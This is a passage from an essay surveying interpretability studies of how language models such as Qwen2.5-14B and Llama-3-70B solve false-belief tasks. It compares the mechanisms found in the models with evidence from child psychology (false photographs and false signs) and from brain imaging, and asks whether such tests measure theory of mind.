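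Zhu and colleagues then tried steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to the outputs of selected heads. The direction that best predicted Noor's view made no real difference. A direction for cases where Noor's view differs from the facts raised the score on false-belief questions to 66% and lowered the score on true-belief questions to 85%. The share of stories on which the model got both questions right rose from 31% to 58%, so steering did more than introduce a new bias. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, steering may have introduced only a bias. The false-belief score rose from 47% to 74% and the true-belief score fell from 73% to 63%, but the share of stories with both right rose only from 37% to 38%.

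### Beer, coffee and tea

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out a more complete mechanism, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a story of the kind they used, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque and neither character sees what the other does, so the right answer to "What does Bob believe is in the cup?" is "unknown".

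According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla, the cup and the drink. When asked about Carla and the cup, it uses their markers to find the marker "second drink", then uses that marker to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these two steps a lookback.

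The best evidence for the intermediate step is an answer that is hard to explain without it. Suppose a second story mentions Carla first and gives her tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of a prompt like this into the model while it answered the question about Carla's coffee. When they copied from the layers after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as it would for the second story. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but it is what one would expect if those layers contain "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story.

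Some stories also say whether one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which Bob cannot see Carla and replaced the activations for that sentence with those for a sentence saying that he can. In layers 10 to 23, this replacement changed the model's answer about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". The model's answer about Bob therefore depended on how it had encoded what Bob could see, and a theory of mind test should detect this dependence.

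However, Bob just doesn't know what is in the cup, so these stories mostly test knowledge rather than false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, the dataset with the story about Noor. They analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, so we learn little about its mistakes. Much of the mechanism also has no obvious connection to minds, since a model could use the same markers to answer a question about what Carla put in the cup.

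### One place for beliefs and facts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where a model separates what someone believes from what is true. A typical prompt was "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by a question about Anna's belief or about the cup. They searched for a small part of the activations that controls the answer, meaning that copying it from a prompt about another colour changes the answer to that colour.

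Steele and colleagues call the part they found for Anna's belief a value slot. It controlled answers about reality almost as well as answers about beliefs. In three models, its effect on one kind of answer was between 87% and 95% of its effect on the other. The models therefore seem to store a colour in much the same way whether it is an object's real colour or the colour someone believes it to be.

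A different part, at the end of the question, selects which colour the model gives. The researchers call it a router. When they copied the belief router from a prompt about another object in another colour, the model always switched from the cup's true colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the other object's colour.

A search like this can find a part of the model that changes the answer when researchers alter it but plays no role in the model's normal working. Steele and colleagues therefore also removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B without copying anything in. The model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

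In the same study, a probe on the activations at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, but the value slot doesn't carry this information. Someone who relied on the probe would have looked for the switch between belief and reality in the wrong place.

When the prompt states Anna's belief, the model only has to repeat it. Steele and colleagues also used prompts in which Carol sees one person paint the cup but not the other, so the model has to infer what Carol thinks. The model stored these inferred beliefs in largely the same slot as stated ones, and changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. In a companion paper, they report that the same arrangement also handles counterfactuals, fiction and other times, which suggests it is not specific to beliefs.

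### What a model learns first

The saved copies of OLMo 2 13B showed that the model generally learned to follow a story's events before it improved on false beliefs. Rivière and colleagues also found that this improvement required both a large enough model and a lot of training text. The smallest OLMo 2 model stayed near chance, as did Pythia models of various sizes, which were trained on about a tenth as much text.

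But late in the first stage of training, as accuracy on false-belief passages rose, accuracy on true-belief passages containing "thinks" suddenly fell. A model that was only getting better at tracking beliefs should not get worse at these. So some of the improvement on false-belief passages may have come from the model's increasing tendency to name the original place after "thinks".

If a model learns to track objects before it learns to answer questions about beliefs, that order alone does not show that the later ability uses the earlier one. Testing this would require intervening on copies of the model saved during training to see whether the parts that track objects also affect answers about beliefs.

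### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's method is specific to minds. They wrote matched prompts about beliefs, photographs and Python lists, all of which can go out of date.

| | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, then Bob moves it to Juniper Lane | Alice sees Bob move the truck before she drives away |
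| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it | A photographer takes the picture after Bob moves it |
| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes |

The question is then where Alice would go to find the truck, where the photograph shows it, or what the item in `b` is. In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps the old items when `a` changes. `b = a` only gives the same list a second name (an alias), so a change to `a` also changes `b`. The right answer is the original value in all the out-of-date cases and the new value in all the up-to-date ones.

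Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters and 1,920 attention heads. Sahin and colleagues ran it on one prompt, recorded a head's output at the last token, and used it to replace the same head's output on another prompt. They repeated this for every head.

The experiment uses two prompts with the same right answer, "Elm Avenue". In the first, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the second, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. If a head carries only the answer, copying its output from the first prompt to the second should make no difference. If it carries something like "use the old location", the model should shift towards "Juniper Lane", which is wrong for both prompts.

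To measure the shift, Sahin and colleagues used logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The difference between the logits of two answers is their log-odds. If $L$ is an answer's logit before the swap and $L^*$ is its logit afterwards, the intervention score is

$$s = \left[L^*(y_{\text{predicted}}) - L^*(y_{\text{correct}})\right] - \left[L(y_{\text{predicted}}) - L(y_{\text{correct}})\right].$$

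In the example, $y_{\text{predicted}}$ is "Juniper Lane" and $y_{\text{correct}}$ is "Elm Avenue". If Juniper Lane's logit is 3 below Elm Avenue's before the swap and 1 below it afterwards, the score is 2. That means the odds of "Juniper Lane" against "Elm Avenue" have risen by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.

Averaging the scores over many pairs of prompts gives a profile of 1,920 numbers that shows how much each head matters. The belief profile correlated 0.76 with the photograph profile and 0.90 with the Python profile, and the photograph and Python profiles correlated 0.85 with each other. Only a few dozen heads had clear effects (49 for beliefs and 19 for photographs), so the correlations probably reflect overlap in a small number of important heads.

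These heads were mostly in layers 29 to 35. A largely different group, in layers 36 to 46, mattered when the researchers changed the answer but not whether the belief was out of date. When they changed both at once, the sum of the two separate profiles predicted the new profile with a correlation of 0.98. The model seems to determine whether to use the old or the new value, and then retrieve it.

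The same heads could still be doing different things in the three tasks. To test this, Sahin and colleagues took the 22 heads that mattered most for out-of-date beliefs and calculated how their average outputs differed between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. They did this separately for beliefs, photographs and code, which gave them three sets of steering directions. On belief prompts, the belief directions shifted the answer by 20.9 logits more than random directions did, the photograph directions by 23.2 and the code directions by 15.6. Applying the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

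The next table gives the size of each shift as a percentage of the shift from the task's own directions.

| Prompts | Directions from beliefs | Directions from photographs | Directions from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The top row is the most striking, especially because the researchers tested the directions from beliefs on the prompts they had come from, which gave those directions an advantage. The other rows show that the overlap is only partial. If the model used exactly the same signal for all three tasks, directions from beliefs should have worked much better on code.

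This is good evidence that Qwen does not answer these questions only by using memorized endings of Sally-Anne stories, since those would not help with a Python list. It could still be using a more abstract habit learned from many kinds of text with the same structure.

### Where something specific to beliefs could be

The study covers three story templates and one code template. Each contains a single change, and none involves beliefs about other beliefs. A partial replication in Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, gave similar results for beliefs and photographs, but Sahin and colleagues steered only Qwen.

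In their stories, the out-of-date answer was always the first place mentioned, so a head that seems to signal "out of date" might instead signal "first place". In the code prompts they could vary position separately, and the swaps still worked when the answer was in the same position in both programs. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the code results, but it could still partly explain the story results. The passages that Trott and colleagues wrote for GPT-3 vary which place comes first, so they would make a good check.

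In another code experiment, the researchers asked about items that had not changed, so the copy and the original still agreed on them. The heads' outputs differed depending on whether the list was a copy, but not detectably on whether the item was out of date. The signal may therefore mean something closer to "this is a separate record" than "this record is now wrong".

The path from the signal to the answer is also only partly clear. When Sahin and colleagues altered the signal just before the attention heads that retrieve the answer, those heads took more information from the other location, as predicted. The answers changed less, with accuracy falling from 93% to 64% on true-belief prompts and only from 97% to 94% on false-belief prompts.

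The most important limit, I think, is one of place, since every swap and edit happened at the last token.

By then the model has read the whole story. Alice driving away, the timing of the photograph and the `.copy()` command may all have led to the same instruction to use the old value, so it is not very surprising that the tasks share machinery at that point. The step that looks most like theory of mind comes earlier, when the model works out that Alice's belief is out of date because she did not see the truck move. Nobody has tested whether the model works this out the same way it works out that a photograph is out of date. Sahin and colleagues say their results don't rule out additional computations specific to beliefs.

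### The wrong ability or a part of the right one?

The attention heads behind Qwen's answers to false-belief stories do much the same job for lists of letters. This does not show that the stories fail to measure theory of mind, because a specific ability can rely on a more general one. Long multiplication, for example, relies on the same addition that people use to check a restaurant bill. But someone who can only add can't do long multiplication, so whether the stories measure theory of mind also depends on what else Qwen can do.

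How to interpret the signal in Qwen depends on what turns it on. If the model can infer what people believe from what they see, hear and remember, in situations unlike the familiar stories, it is reasonable to say that its theory of mind is partly built from general parts. If phrases such as "out of sight" simply trigger the signal, the stories measure how well the model keeps an old value apart from a new one, and calling that "theory of mind" overstates the ability.

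Researchers could find out by varying the reason for the mistake. Alice might be asleep when the truck moves, or see it move and then hear a false report that it has gone back. Researchers could also check whether the signal is on when the model answers wrongly, for example when it says that Sam believes a transparent bag of popcorn contains chocolate. If it is, the model is probably reacting to the form of the story instead of to what Sam can see.

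Even before anyone does this, the finding limits what a high score shows by itself. A model could score well because it handles outdated information well, even if it understands people poorly. Testing many models on matched photograph stories would help. If the belief and photograph scores always rose and fell together, the belief scores would provide no evidence of anything specific to minds.

### Photographs and signs in child psychology

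Psychologists have had a similar argument about children. In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik introduced the false-photograph task, in which children say where an object is in an outdated picture. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?* reports that most three-year-olds fail both this task and the false-belief task, and most four-year-olds pass both.

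This suggests that young children may have trouble with any conflict between an earlier situation and the present one, and not with beliefs in particular. But *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* points out that autistic children, and deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign, reliably pass the photograph task while struggling with false beliefs. This would be hard to explain if the two tasks required exactly the same abilities.

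In *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, Leekam (2016) gives a reason to doubt that photographs are the right comparison for false beliefs. A "false" photograph correctly shows an earlier situation, whereas a false belief misrepresents the present one. A better match is a signpost that still shows an ice cream van at the playground after the van has moved to the church. Children's scores on false signs correlate strongly with their scores on false beliefs, even after controlling for age and photograph-task scores. Training on either signs or beliefs can also improve performance on the other, but training does not carry over between photographs and beliefs. In the studies Leekam describes, autistic children did as badly on signs as on beliefs. Leekam concludes that they have difficulty with representations in general, mental or not.

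In Qwen, by contrast, steering directions derived from photograph tasks worked very well on belief tasks. The results do not contradict each other, because steering a model differs from teaching a child, but they hint that Qwen may group these tasks differently from children. A copied Python list has the same weakness as a photograph, because it accurately records how the original used to be. Adding false signs to Sahin and colleagues' design would make the comparison with beliefs much closer.

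### What brain scans can and cannot compare

In adults, the argument centres on the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the right ear. Researchers scan people while they read short stories about false beliefs and about outdated photographs. In a belief story from Schurz and Perner's *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* (2015), Emily believes John's claim that his Ford is a Porsche. In a photograph story from the same paper, the wind blows an apple off a branch after someone has photographed it there. The belief stories produce more activity than the photograph stories in this region and several others, and *Taking common ground into account* (2018) found the same result. Many researchers have inferred that people have brain machinery specifically for thinking about mental states.

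Other results are less clear. Schurz and Perner used a meta-analysis of six kinds of theory of mind task to compare nine theories. According to one, the region represents thoughts and beliefs but not feelings, yet it was also active when people judged feelings from photographs of eyes. The results fitted better with a more general theory, in which a neighbouring area deals with differences in perspective, including the difference between what a false sign shows and what is true. However, Perner helped to develop that theory, and it made no clear prediction for one of the six tasks.

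The temporo-parietal junction may well contain both general and specialised parts. Earlier scans had seemed to place thinking about minds and shifting attention to something unexpected in the same spot. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, used high-resolution scans to separate the two. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, scanned people during five tasks. One part of the region was active in all five, while others were specific to shifting attention, spotting odd items or attributing beliefs.

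The studies of people and of Qwen used methods that detect different things, so their results don't show that people have special machinery for beliefs while Qwen uses general machinery. Subtracting the brain activity for photographs from the activity for beliefs removes whatever the two tasks share, so it would hide a mechanism like the one in Qwen. Correlating the profiles of heads reveals what the tasks share but can easily miss a few heads that matter only for beliefs. A fair comparison would use both methods on both people and Qwen. Scans also show which regions are active, but not how the answer would change if they were inactive, so the evidence about Qwen is stronger on that point.

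### How close this comes to a causal account

These interventions come closer than any correlation between test scores to meeting Borsboom and colleagues' demand that differences in the ability cause differences in scores, because the researchers changed something inside the model and the answer changed as they had predicted. The results also weaken Freiesleben's point that researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, since the new mechanisms are broader, though still far from covering theory of mind as a whole.

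The interventions show that a signal for choosing between old and new information is a cause of Qwen's answers. This is good causal evidence that the test measures that ability in Qwen. To claim that it measures theory of mind, one would still have to show that the signal depends on a real understanding of what people know. The computation-matching standard would also require evidence that people use a similar process.

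Another limitation is that Borsboom's definition concerns differences between test-takers. The signal might be necessary for Qwen's right answers without explaining why one model scores 60% and another 90%, just as a car needs wheels to move but wheels do not explain why some cars are faster than others. The stronger models might mainly be better at following a long story.

Researchers could close this gap by measuring the signal in many models and checking whether it predicts their false-belief scores. They could then weaken it in a strong model and see whether those scores fall while scores on unrelated tasks stay the same. Sahin and colleagues made a small start on the second test by adding the signal to Qwen. This left the model's most likely next word unchanged on 99% of unrelated prompts. But on simple questions that asked where something was and involved no beliefs, it lowered the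 probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.63, as one might expect of a general mechanism.

All of these experiments require access to a model's weights. Outsiders can't run them on the leading commercial models, so evidence about how those models pass false-belief tests would have to come from the companies that sell them.
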